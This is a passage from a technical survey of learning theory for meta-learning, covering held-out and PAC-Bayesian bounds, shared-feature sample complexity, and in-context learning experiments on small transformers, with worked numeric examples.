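To bound the average error on new tasks, a developer can hold out whole tasks, adapt to each one's support set and measure the error on its query set. With h held-out tasks, the binary KL between the average measured error and the transfer risk is at most log(1/δ)/h, with probability at least 1 − δ. If 100 of the 1,000 tasks in the running example are held out and the learner makes no query errors on them, its transfer risk is at most 0.03, compared with 0.16 for the best PAC-Bayesian bound that uses training error. For a learner with a query error of 37%, such as MAML on miniImageNet, 100 held-out tasks would guarantee an error of at most 49%, and 1,000 would guarantee at most 41%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the size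 of the network, but the held-out tasks must be independent draws from the environment.

For a single task, the developer can hold out some of the examples and count the model's mistakes on them. Foong and colleagues compare two ways of turning that count into a guarantee on the error rate. The binomial-tail bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of making that many mistakes or fewer is at least δ. The Chernoff bound, based on the binary KL function, is simpler but looser. With no mistakes on 15 held-out examples, both bounds are 0.18. With one mistake, the binomial-tail bound is 0.28 and the Chernoff bound is 0.33. On tasks of 30 to 60 examples, PAC-Bayesian bounds with a learned prior were competitive with the Chernoff bound but not with the binomial-tail bound.

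Held-out examples would also have given lower bounds in the experiments on class pairs. If the bottleneck with examples and a message had adapted to half of each new task's examples with the same error as before, testing on the other half would have guaranteed an error of at most about 0.17 on MNIST, compared with the published bound of 0.280. On CIFAR100, the guarantee would have been about 0.39, compared with a published bound of 0.745, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

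On shuffled pixels, the shared subspace gives a bound for the training tasks that is 9.5 points above the training error. Holding out a tenth of the images in each of the 30 tasks would leave 6,000 test images, enough for a guarantee within 1.6 points of the measured test error.

PAC-Bayesian and compression bounds have an advantage when labels are too scarce to set aside, because they let the learner use every example both to learn and to certify the result. Foong and colleagues argue that PAC-Bayesian bounds will compete with the best held-out tests on small tasks only if a new kind of proof makes them reduce to the binomial tail when the posterior equals the prior. The sample-compression bound already becomes exactly the binomial tail when nothing passes through the bottleneck, but it adds a penalty for every choice the encoder makes, and that penalty is large with 25 examples.

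A learner can also minimise these bounds during training, whereas a held-out set loses its guarantee if the developer uses it to choose between models without correcting for the choice. The correction is small for a short list of candidates. Choosing the best of 1,000 trained models on 100 held-out tasks raises the bound from 0.03 to 0.09 if the chosen model makes no query errors. The correction becomes large when training searches over millions of weights, but that search also makes the divergence in a PAC-Bayesian bound large.

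## 2016 to 2026, the fewest examples and tasks that can suffice

The PAC-Bayesian bounds give numbers of tasks and examples that suffice but may be more than necessary. To find the minimum, theorists have to state exactly what the tasks have in common, and most have studied tasks that share a small set of features. They found that a learner can identify these features from training tasks that are too small to solve separately, but that a new task still needs more examples than there are features.

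### Tasks that share a few features

In the standard model, each input is a list of d numbers, and a linear map shared by all tasks turns it into r features, with r much smaller than d. Each task has its own weights for the features. In regression, the output is the weighted sum of the features plus noise. In classification, the label depends on whether the weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so the classifier is a halfspace, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary.

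The map has about dr free parameters and each task adds about r, so this is a case of Baxter's a + b/n law. The calculations below use d = 100 and r = 5. A regression learner that starts from scratch has an excess squared error of order d/k on a task with k examples. Given the map, its excess error would be of order r/k, so it would need one-twentieth as many examples.

Without the map, a learner's classification error also has a lower bound. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015; published in a journal in 2016) uses an earlier result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The result covers every algorithm that does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes, including all kernel methods. With 25 examples in 100 dimensions, any such algorithm has an error of at least 22%, with 95% probability.

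### A term that depends only on the number of tasks

Maurer and colleagues bound the excess error on new tasks for a learner that fits the map and all the training tasks together. They draw tasks from an environment, as Baxter does, and assume k = m. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, translate the bound into the regression model, where it is of order

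r√(d/n) + √(r/k)

The first term comes from learning the map, and adding examples to the training tasks doesn't reduce it. Maurer and colleagues explain this with an imagined environment in which every task consists of a single point, so further examples add no information, as in the earlier case of tasks with only one label.

In classification, they recommend using well over r²d tasks, where r²d is 2,500 here. Their bound is still vacuous at 25 examples per task, however many tasks there are, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage over learning such small tasks separately.

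### Counting every training example

The single-point environment is an extreme case, and two groups found conditions that exclude it. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, proved a bound on the excess error of order

dr/(nm) + r/k

The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, from the same month, is of order

dr²/(nm) + r/k

Both leave out constants and logarithms. The first term now contains nm, the total number of training examples, so more examples per training task help as much as more training tasks.

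The two results differ in how few examples a training task can have. Du and colleagues require m to be well above d, so each training task must have enough examples for ordinary regression to solve it without transfer. This excludes tasks with 25 examples in 100 dimensions. They also require at least 2r training tasks. But they allow the inputs to have different distributions in different tasks, and similar bounds hold for non-linear features.

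Tripuraneni and colleagues require only that the total, nm, be above roughly dr². A single example per task is enough if there are enough tasks. Their method takes three steps:

1. For each training example with input x and output y, compute the matrix y² · xxᵀ.
2. Average these matrices over all examples from all tasks.
3. Keep the r directions in which the average is largest.

The method works because y tends to be far from zero when x has a large component along the task's weight vector, and all the weight vectors lie in the shared feature space. Weighting by y² therefore makes the average larger in the shared directions and leaves it equal across all the others. Squaring also prevents tasks with opposite weights from cancelling each other out. The method can be used without knowing which examples belong to which task.

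However, it relies on Gaussian inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for the more usual approach, which fits the map and all the task weights together by gradient descent. Once there are more than d tasks, their guarantee requires at least about r⁴ examples per task (625 here). The error in the map then shrinks with m but not with n.

The extra factor of r in their rate comes from covering any new task, whereas Du and colleagues average over new tasks whose weights favour no particular direction. For one arbitrary new task, Du and colleagues' bound becomes dr²/(nm) + r²/m + r/k, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce the middle term.

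### Task diversity as a condition

Both groups also need the training tasks to be diverse. The diversity, ν, is calculated from the tasks' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. For each direction in the feature space, the squared components of these vectors along that direction are averaged over the tasks, and ν is the smallest of these averages. It is at most 1/r, or 0.2 here, and reaches that value when the tasks use all directions equally. The two rates above assume that ν is within a constant factor of 1/r.

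If no training task uses some direction, ν is zero. The training data then contain no information about that direction, and no method can recover the whole map. Uneven tasks also increase the number of examples needed. Suppose that 1% of tasks depend only on the fifth feature and the rest use the other four evenly, so that ν = 0.01. To keep the same bound on the error in the map, the method of Tripuraneni and colleagues would need 400 times as many examples as with evenly spread tasks. Their lower bound also has a term that grows as diversity falls, but only in proportion to 1/ν, or by a factor of 20 here. The two bounds therefore leave open how many more examples uneven tasks require.

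Maurer and colleagues need no such condition, because they bound the average error over an environment. A feature that few training tasks use is likely to be rare among new tasks as well, so getting it wrong does little harm on average. Diversity matters for a guarantee about a particular new task, which may depend entirely on the rare feature. (In experiments on transformers, "task diversity" often just means the number of different training tasks.)

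### The case of 100 dimensions and five features

To compare the three rates, suppose we want the cost of learning the map and the cost of learning the new task to be 0.1 each. Setting all the constants and logarithms to 1 gives:

| Result | Condition on m | Training tasks needed | Examples of the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer, total error of 0.1 | – | – | 1,000 |
| Maurer and colleagues | m = k | 250,000 | 500 |
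| Du and colleagues | Well above 100 | 25 with m = 200 | 50 |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | None | 1,000 with m = 25, or 125 with m = 200 | 50 |

These rates are proportions, not guarantees, since the true constants may be large. In the running example (n = 1,000 and m = 25), with 25 examples of a new task, the last rate gives 0.1 for the map and 0.2 for the new task. Regression without transfer would give 4, which is worse than always predicting zero.

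Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error in learning the map. For every method, there is some map for which, with probability at least 1/4, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true feature spaces is at least of order √(dr/(nm)). Learning an accurate map therefore takes well over dr = 500 examples in total, however they are divided among tasks. Their own method needs about r times as many examples as this lower bound, so it is not far from the best possible.

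Transfer can also do harm, because the error of a poorly estimated map can exceed the d/k error of learning the new task from scratch. By their calculation, when tasks are diverse, transfer is sure to help only if the ratio of training examples to new-task examples is much greater than r², or 25 to 1.

### Seven examples per task

The regression results depend on assumptions about the inputs. In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) allowed any input distribution but required every task to be perfectly solvable with the right map. They found that the exact minimum for halfspaces is r + 2 examples per training task, which is seven here. With r + 1, learning the map is impossible, no matter how many tasks there are.

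For example, with two features, a straight line can always separate three points that are not all on one line, whatever their labels. Three examples therefore fit almost any map and give no evidence for or against it. Four points can be inseparable, such as the corners of a square where only opposite corners share a label. If a map places four examples of a solvable task this way, the map must be wrong.

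The learner therefore tests each candidate map on all the small training sets, and chooses one under which every set is separable. It never has to find an accurate classifier for any training task. The proof that this works has three parts:

1. Suppose a map is bad for some task, so that even the best halfspace on its features has an error of ε. A large enough sample from that task is then inseparable with probability at least 1/2.
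2. By a classical result in geometry, every inseparable set contains an inseparable subset of at most r + 2 points. A random choice of r + 2 points from the large sample therefore has some chance of exposing the bad map.
3. Each training set now acts as one example in an ordinary learning problem, in which the predictors are the candidate maps and the prediction is always "separable". Standard theory gives the number of training sets needed to rule out every bad map at once.

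The chance in the second part can be tiny. Suppose that 60 examples are enough to make inseparability at least as likely as not. There are about 386 million ways to choose seven of them, so the proof guarantees only a chance of one in 772 million that a given training task exposes the map. The number of tasks that suffices is correspondingly large:

n = dr² · O(log(1/ε)/ε)^(r + 2)

At ε = 0.1, with the hidden constant set to 1, this upper bound is about 9 trillion tasks. The constant is raised to the seventh power, so the actual bound could be much higher. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that r + 2 examples per task are necessary, but they do not prove that this many tasks are necessary.

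A simpler problem needs only two examples per task. Suppose every teacher ranks essays by the same hidden score but has a different pass mark. One essay that a teacher passed and one that the same teacher failed show which has the higher score, though they show little about the pass mark. The number of tasks needed is of order d · log(1/ε)/ε², or about 23,000 for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, again without the constant. This number is much smaller because the chance that a random pair exposes a bad score is at least the square of that score's error.

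Both results, like Baxter's theorem, bound the error of the best classifier on the learned features, so neither is a few-shot guarantee. Finding a good classifier for a new task still takes about r/ε² examples, or 500 at ε = 0.1. The training tasks have few examples each and the new task needs many, which is the reverse of the usual few-shot setting.

The method also depends on perfect labels, because if some are wrong, even the right map will leave some training sets inseparable. Aliakbarpour and colleagues' separate results for this case need about r · log(1/ε)/ε² examples per task, or roughly 1,150 here. About d tasks are then enough, but only if the learner keeps all the training data and solves every task again whenever a new one arrives. For a learner that outputs a fixed map, their bound on the number of tasks is of order dr²/ε⁴, or 25 million.

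They also examined how well a learner can do on the training tasks. If there are no more tasks than features, the shared map does not reduce the number of examples needed per task in the worst case. With up to five tasks in 100 dimensions, 25 examples per task are too few for any learner to guarantee an average error of at most 1/8 with probability 7/8. With more tasks than features, the number of examples needed per task falls towards a level proportional to the number of features.

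### What training data cannot replace

Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, studied whether enough training data could make up for having almost no examples of the new task. They looked for the lowest error that any learner can guarantee when the tasks are as unfavourable as possible, without assuming that tasks are random draws from an environment.

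Their proof turns estimation into a guessing game. Take J possible tasks whose parameters are at least 2δ apart. A learner that estimates the new task's parameters to within δ could also name the task, which takes log₂ J bits of information. Suppose that each example of the new task supplies at most α bits. The training tasks are different from the new one, so they help only by eliminating candidates. For n + 1 < J, this gives

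worst-case loss ≥ L · (log₂(J − n) − kα − 1)/log₂ J

where L is the loss from an estimate that is off by δ. The number of examples per training task, m, does not appear, so the bound holds even if the learner knows every training task perfectly.

For example, with 1,024 possible tasks, the learner needs 10 bits to identify the task. If each new example supplies at most 0.2 bits, 25 examples supply at most 5. The worst-case loss is then at least 0.4L without training tasks and at least 0.3L with 512. Perfect knowledge of half the environment provides only one bit, which is the most that five examples of the new task can supply.

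A second version of the bound does include m. In it, a training example counts for only 1/(J − 1) as much as an example of the new task, so the 25,000 training examples of the running example would count as about 24 new ones. For linear regression with d input dimensions, the discount becomes 2^(−d), and the lower bound is of order

dσ²/(2^(−d) · nm + k)

where σ² is the noise variance. With d = 20, a million training examples count as roughly one new one, and with d = 100 their effect is negligible. That leaves the d/k rate of learning without transfer.

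This is consistent with the much better rates for shared features, because those results assume that the tasks' weights lie in a space of r dimensions, while the regression bound of Lucas and colleagues lets them point in any direction. Their bounds therefore rule out a learner that transfers well regardless of what the tasks have in common, and one that reaches zero error on every new task after studying a few training tasks exhaustively. The bounds still allow a low average error on tasks from a favourable environment.

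To derive an upper bound, they analysed regression tasks whose weights scatter around a common centre, as Pentina and Lampert's PL-G assumes. With unlimited examples of many training tasks, the effect on their bound is like giving the new task about 2σ²/σ_θ² extra examples, where σ² is the noise variance and σ_θ² is the variance of the weights around the centre. Training data therefore help most when the tasks are similar and their labels are noisy. The gain is equivalent to about 20 examples if the noise variance is ten times σ_θ², but only a fifth of an example if it is a tenth of σ_θ².

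The upper and lower bounds don't match when there are many tasks. The lower bound allows the error to reach zero if the training tasks cover the whole environment, even with few new examples, but the upper bound doesn't fall to zero. Lucas and colleagues suspect that their lower bound is too weak. In their simulations of polynomial regression, adding tasks reduced the error sharply at first, but then the error levelled off and extra examples of the new task became more useful. With MAML on sine curves, more training data and more new examples both helped, until the noise on the new task was too great for any learner to succeed.

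### A scaling law for the new task

In the shared-feature rates, more training data reduce the error from learning the map but leave the r/k term unchanged. In practice, models pretrained on more data often learn new tasks with fewer examples, a pattern known as a data scaling law. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui proved in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (June 2026) that training data can also change how fast the error falls as k grows.

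Their learner chooses features that allow simple predictors. For each training task and each candidate set of features, it fits predictors of increasing complexity, such as a growing number of non-zero weights. It then uses Lepski's method to pick the lowest complexity beyond which the predictions change by no more than the noise would explain. It scores each set of features by the highest complexity that any training task needs, and chooses the set with the lowest score. More examples per training task make these complexity estimates more accurate.

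The theorem covers regression and rests on four assumptions:

- For any set of features, the error of the best predictor falls as a power of the allowed complexity.
- The family of possible features is not too large, in two technical senses.
- Random draws of training tasks have a reasonable chance of landing close to any task in the environment, as measured by how fast it can be learned.
- The noise has no heavy tails.

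With high probability, the excess error on a new task is then at most of order

(k/log k)^(−β + O(1/(log m)^γ))

where β is the best exponent that any features in the family allow on the hardest task, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The number of tasks, n, has to grow only like a power of log m.

The bound improves very slowly with m, so adding examples to each training task does little for few-shot learning. Even with the favourable values β = 0.8, γ = 1 and hidden constants of 1, increasing m from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples per training task moves the exponent only from about −0.66 to −0.73. The bound falls from 0.26 to 0.23 for a new task with 25 examples, and from 0.038 to 0.027 for one with 1,000.

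No one has yet found a concrete family of features that satisfies the second assumption, so the theorem does not yet apply to any known network. Fukuchi and colleagues call finding such a family an important open problem.

Their experiments test a simpler version of the idea, a penalty on the size of the network's weights, measured by the spectral norm. They added it to four methods: MAML, a version of MAML that uses only first derivatives, prototypical networks, and R2-D2, which fits a ridge regression to learned features. They trained on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks with varying amounts of data, then fine-tuned each network on varying numbers of CIFAR-10 images. The penalty lowered the test error, and penalising other norms also helped. This supports a preference for simple predictors, but the experiments used classification instead of regression and a weight penalty instead of Lepski's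 method, so they do not directly test the predicted exponent.

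## 2023 to 2026, tests on transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

MAML and the shared-feature methods learn a new task by fitting weights to its examples. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can often learn a task from a few solved examples in their input text, the prompt, without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and study it by training small transformers on artificial tasks, for which they can choose n, m and k freely and calculate the best possible prediction. As the number of training tasks grows, these transformers go from recognising tasks from training to solving new ones, a change that none of the bounds predicts.

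### The prompt as a support set

In the usual experiment, a task is a vector w of d numbers, where d is the number of input dimensions. Each example is an input x with an output y = w·x plus noise. The prompt lists k examples (the support set) and then one more input (the query). The transformer adapts to the task and predicts the query's output in a single computation.

Training on n tasks with m examples each fixes the weights before testing. The weights therefore store a learning algorithm, as in Zakerinia and colleagues' bound for learned algorithms. A task may appear in many training prompts with new examples each time, so m can be far larger than the number of examples in one prompt.

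Training often scores the model's prediction for each example in a prompt, given only the earlier examples. This is a form of query scoring, so there is no task-level gap.

### From recognising old tasks to solving new ones

Earlier experiments drew a new task for every training prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead fixed a list of n tasks, with n up to about a million, and built all the training prompts from it. Inputs had 8 dimensions, prompts held up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The training tasks and the new tasks came from the same Gaussian distribution.

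In the main comparison, every transformer was trained on 128 million prompts, or about 2 billion examples, so more tasks meant fewer examples per task. At n = 32,768, for instance, m was about 62,500. Each task was drawn independently, unlike in the image experiments that split a fixed number of labels.

They compared the transformer with two rules:

- The lookup rule is the best possible one for the training tasks. It averages the n training vectors, giving the most weight to those that fit the prompt.
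- Ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible rule for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the lookup rule, almost perfectly on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its error on new tasks fell well below the lookup rule's, and at 32,768 tasks the transformer did about as well as ridge regression. Its error on the training tasks was then higher than the lookup rule's, so it had not fully minimised its training objective.

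A transformer that follows the lookup rule uses its support set only to work out which training task the examples resemble, whereas the memorising learners of Yin and colleagues do not use theirs.

The error fell gradually as n increased. A threshold appeared only when Raventós and colleagues trained on two or four times as many prompts with the same list of tasks. The extra training moved the predictions away from ridge regression when there were between about 1,000 and 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. Below the threshold, a larger m therefore made the transformer worse at new tasks, whereas in a bound with fixed divergences a larger m can only help.

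The threshold was roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 dimensions, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The lookup rule would need far more tasks, because the number of vectors needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

The threshold also depended on the network and the training method. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network wider or deeper raised it. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. A theory based on the environment alone therefore could not predict the threshold.

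A single-environment bound applies because the new tasks are, in the bounds' terms, ordinary draws from the training environment, although Raventós and colleagues describe them as fundamentally new. The failure below the threshold is an environment-level gap.

### Counts for a one-layer model

A much simpler model allows exact calculations. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, analysed a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the transformer's main component. It predicts in three steps:

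1. Average y·x over the examples in the prompt.
2. Multiply the result by a learned d × d matrix, Γ.
3. Take the dot product with the query input.

This amounts to one step of gradient descent from zero, with Γ as the step size. In their theorem, each task appears in one prompt, and stochastic gradient descent passes over the n tasks once. As a fraction of the variance of y, the expected excess error over the best Γ is at most of order

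optimisation error + d_eff · (log n)/n

The effective dimension, d_eff, is at most d², the number of entries in Γ. If we set the constant to 1 and ignore the optimisation error, a 10% excess requires about 5,500 tasks for d = 8 and 1.4 million for d = 100.

The number of tasks needed can be much lower when a few input directions carry most of the variance. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, a corollary gives an excess of about 0.01 for a million tasks with 25-example prompts, for any d. In this case, longer training prompts raise the number of tasks needed, as in Li and Yang's result.

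Wu and colleagues also show that the best one-layer model comes close to ridge regression if training and test prompts have similar lengths. If training prompts are much longer than the k-example test prompts, the model gives too much weight to the examples in a short prompt. For example, if the i-th input direction has variance 1/i² and k = 25, the excess error, up to constant factors, is 0.2 for ridge regression, 0.4 for a model trained on 100-example prompts, and 0.8 for one trained on 400-example prompts. This is another case of the penalty that Ding and colleagues found when training tasks have more examples than new ones.

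The comparison with ridge regression assumes that the noise is at least comparable to the signal, but in the 8-dimensional experiment the signal had 32 times the variance of the noise. For a 16-example prompt in that experiment, Wu and colleagues' formula gives an excess squared error of 2.9 for the best one-layer model, compared with less than 0.3 for ridge regression and 8 for always predicting zero. The theorem's task count therefore applies to a much weaker learner than the transformers that matched ridge regression.

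In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu and colleagues (2024) allowed several prompts to share a task, so the number of prompts could differ from the number of tasks. They found a transition from memorising to generalising where the number of training tasks, n, passes the input dimension, d. A short calculation for very long prompts shows why. The average of y·x is then essentially the task vector, so the matrix Γ has to leave all n training vectors unchanged. If n is less than d, these vectors span only n directions, and the smallest suitable matrix deletes everything outside them. A new task with no preferred direction then loses a fraction 1 − n/d of its squared length on average, which is half at n = d/2 and a tenth at n = 0.9d. The loss is zero from n = d onwards. With shorter prompts, the change around n = d is more gradual.

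These two results are consistent because learning the d² entries of Γ can take on the order of d² prompts, but those prompts need only about d different tasks. The transition comes much earlier than in the full transformer, probably because Γ is too small to store a long list of tasks, which makes memorising impossible once n exceeds d.

### New tasks from a different environment

Both one-layer results assume that training tasks and new tasks have the same distribution. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. In high dimensions, the one-layer model's error is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the new tasks only through their overall size. The second measures misalignment, and is large when the new tasks vary in directions where the training tasks varied little.

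They checked the formula by simulation with d = 120, prompts of 240 examples and 57,600 training prompts. As n increased, the error fell steadily when test tasks had the same distribution as training tasks, but rose for some poorly aligned test tasks. A single-environment bound doesn't cover such tasks, and it can decrease with n while their error increases. The formula also shows that training on the test distribution is not always best. The same alignment measure predicted the performance of non-linear transformers.

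A model can sometimes solve tasks from a distribution it wasn't trained on. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew training tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces. If half the training tasks use inputs 1 and 2 and the other half use inputs 1 and 3, one-layer linear attention can solve a task that uses all three inputs, even though such a task has zero probability in training. It can't solve a task that depends on a fourth input. In general, it succeeds on tasks within the span of the training subspaces, and its error on a task outside the span depends on the angle between the task and the span.

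Kwon and colleagues point out that "task diversity" can mean either the number of tasks from one family or the number of different families. Adding tasks from the same two subspaces increases n, but extending the span requires a new subspace.

### Newer bounds in n, m and k

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the squared error of any in-context predictor into the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the predictor's excess error over the best possible predictor. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises the result, the posterior variance depends only on the environment and the prompt length, so no predictor can reduce it.

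Apart from a division by the dimension, Raventós and colleagues measured this gap directly, as the transformer's average squared distance from ridge regression on new tasks. For one type of transformer, the theorem bounds the Bayes gap by a sum of order

w^(−2α/d_eff) + w/(nm) + 1/n

up to logarithms. Here w is a size parameter, α and d_eff describe how smooth and how complex the ideal rule is, and n counts training prompts with m examples each. A larger w approximates the ideal rule better but takes more data to train. If 2α/d_eff is 1, the best w is √(nm), and the sum is about 0.014 for n = 1,000 and m = 25 with all constants set to 1.

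These rates are fast partly because the loss is the squared error. More examples per task shrink only the middle term, so the 1/n term remains, as it must in the single-point environment of Maurer and colleagues.

The theorem doesn't separate the training prompt length from k. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, do so, for k up to m. Their bound on the excess error is of order

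n^(−1/s) + m^(−1/q) + k^(−1/q) + 1/m

where q is the number of input and output dimensions together, and s, which is greater than 2, measures the complexity of the environment. The proof treats the examples in a prompt as an estimate of the task's whole distribution and assumes that similar distributions lead to similar predictions. The same rates hold for models that predict each example from earlier ones and for models that fill in masked examples.

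Estimating a whole distribution is much harder than estimating a regression line, so convergence is very slow. With 8 input dimensions and one output, q is 9, and halving the term for k takes 512 times as many examples. In ordinary regression with long prompts, doubling the number of examples halves the excess error.

For a fixed total of N = nm examples, the best m in this bound is proportional to N^(q/(s + q)), so it keeps growing with N. With s = 8, q = 9, N = 25,000 and all constants set to 1, the best split is about 117 tasks with 213 examples each. In the MAML experiments of Cioba and colleagues, the best m instead levelled off as N grew.

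If new tasks come from a different environment, Liu and colleagues add a term to the bound that is proportional to the transport distance between the two environments. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The bound then holds under a shift, but harmless shifts loosen it too. For example, the three-input task described earlier would add to the distance, although the one-layer model solves it.

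Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, apply a two-level PAC-Bayesian argument to language models that people prompt in words. The prior and posterior are distributions over prompts, with KL divergence D. In its square-root form, the bound on the gap is

√[ (D + log(2nC₁/δ)) / (λ₁m) ] + √[ (D + log(2C₂/δ)) / (λ₂n) ]

The constants come from assumptions about how the losses vary, which the proof needs because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. With both λs set to 2 and both Cs to 1, the running example gives 0.89, of which 0.78 comes from the term divided by m. As in Amit and Meir's bound, that term contains log n and does not shrink as tasks are added.

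This bound does not include k, the number of examples in the prompt. Its m is the number of examples used to evaluate the model on a task, and the distribution over prompts is the same for every task. The bound therefore suits a general instruction better than a few-shot prompt.

A separate result limits what any prompt can achieve. Take K equally likely tasks, and suppose that any single way of responding has an average loss of at least g on every pair of them. If the prompt conveys at most B nats about which task is meant, the average loss over these tasks is at least

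g · (1 − (B + log 2)/log K)

With 1,024 tasks and 3 nats, that is 0.47g. More training tasks can't lower it. In one of their examples, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale, so different severities produce the same prompt. More examples in the prompt help only if they raise B. The argument resembles the guessing game of Lucas and colleagues.

The results depend on the three sample sizes as follows, with constants and most logarithms left out:

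| Result | Training tasks (n) | Examples per training task (m) | Examples in the prompt (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | d_eff/n | Best when close to k | Close to ridge regression if m ≈ k |
| Wakayama and Suzuki | 1/n | w/(nm) | Posterior variance, not separate from m |
| Liu and colleagues | n^(−1/s) | m^(−1/q) + 1/m | k^(−1/q) |
| Mguni and colleagues | √(D/n) | √((D + log n)/m) | Absent |

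### Experiments from 2026

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) varied the input dimension from 50 to 1,000, the prompt length from 5 to 80 and the number of tasks per training step from 50 to 2,000. Each task was to separate two clusters of points centred on μ and −μ. The paper's main model, like Wu and colleagues' linear attention, multiplies an average over the prompt by a learned matrix.

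With 500 dimensions and 20 examples per prompt, the first measured accuracy on new tasks was about 56% with 50 tasks per training step, 95% with 1,000 and 98% with 2,000. The matrix starts at zero, so these measurements probably follow a single step, in which case the number of tasks per step is n. Even with 50 tasks per step, accuracy reached 100% within 25 steps, or 1,250 tasks. This easy problem therefore needs far fewer tasks than the matrix's 250,000 entries would suggest.

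Prompt length had a similar effect. With 5 examples in the prompt, accuracy started at 75% and reached 99% by step 20, while with 80 examples it started at 98%.

In one setting with 50 dimensions and a weaker signal, accuracy stopped at about 95%, close to the 95.5% or so that the best possible rule would achieve with 20 examples to estimate μ. Chandrupatla and colleagues interpret the plateau as difficulty generalising to query points, but more training tasks could not have helped, because the limit came from k. The experiment also can't show memorisation, since it drew new tasks at every step.

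In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used related tasks on integers, such as addition, digit sums and greatest common divisors. They trained transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks with the same number of training steps, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this tests transfer between tasks rather than learning from a prompt.

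One new task was to find the predecessor of a number. Its closest relative, finding the successor, was among the eight training tasks but not among the four. After fine-tuning on 20 examples, accuracy was:

| Earlier training | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks | 72.2% |
| 8 tasks with successor removed | 16.6% |
| 16 tasks | 21.0% |
| 16 tasks, twice as many steps | 36.1% |

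Removing one related task lowered accuracy by 56 points. The other seven tasks each got slightly more training, so a lack of training on them can't explain the drop. Doubling the training steps in the 16-task run gave each task as much training as in the eight-task run. Accuracy rose, but only to half that of the eight-task run, so less training per task explains only part of the decline from 8 tasks to 16. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each setting had three runs and some had standard deviations above 10 points.

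The effect was also specific to this pair of tasks. After training on eight tasks, accuracy from 20 examples was 8.2% for modular addition, 0.9% for least common multiples and 0% for sorting.

In a parallel experiment on permutations, accuracy on new tasks rose from 16.6% after training on one task to 33.6% after 16. An untrained network reached 34.3%, but with a higher learning rate. When both used the same learning rate, the network trained on 16 tasks was more accurate than the untrained one by 11.7 points at the lower rate and 3.0 points at the higher rate.

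Meng and colleagues chose their tasks by hand, so n does not count random draws from an environment. Even if they had drawn the tasks at random, 16 would be too few for a tight guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence still allows a gap of 0.31 for a learner fixed in advance.

### Sharp transitions and upper bounds

The measured curves do not closely follow the smooth decay of the bounds. In the cluster experiment, the first measured error fell from 44% to 5% as n rose from 50 to 1,000, a factor of about 9, whereas 1/√n would give 4.5. The long-prompt error of linear attention falls linearly and reaches zero at n = d. The full transformer's error changes gradually, but Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would become a sharp transition with unlimited training prompts per task.

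None of this contradicts an upper bound, which only requires the true gap to stay below a certain curve. The gap can stay high and then drop suddenly while remaining below that curve. A sudden improvement could contradict only a lower bound, such as those for shared features.

In the 8-dimensional experiment, the PAC-Bayesian bound is too high to be informative at the number of tasks where the transformer starts to depart from the lookup rule. The network has about 1.6 million weights. If training moves each weight by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, D is about 7,900 nats. With one observation per task and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is then vacuous below about 4,000 tasks. It falls to 0.49 at 16,384 tasks and 0.35 at 32,768, and its curve does not bend at the threshold.

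This smoothness comes from holding D fixed. A learner that follows the lookup rule has to store its training tasks. Storing each task's eight Gaussian numbers to within about 0.1 takes at least 18.4 nats, so D grows by at least that much with every task. D/n therefore never falls below 18.4, and the bound stays near 3 or above however many tasks there are. Ridge regression is the same rule for any n, so a learner that has found it doesn't need to store more as tasks are added, and its bound can shrink like 1/√n. A PAC-Bayesian bound can separate the two kinds of learner through D, but it can't predict the number of tasks at which training switches from one to the other.
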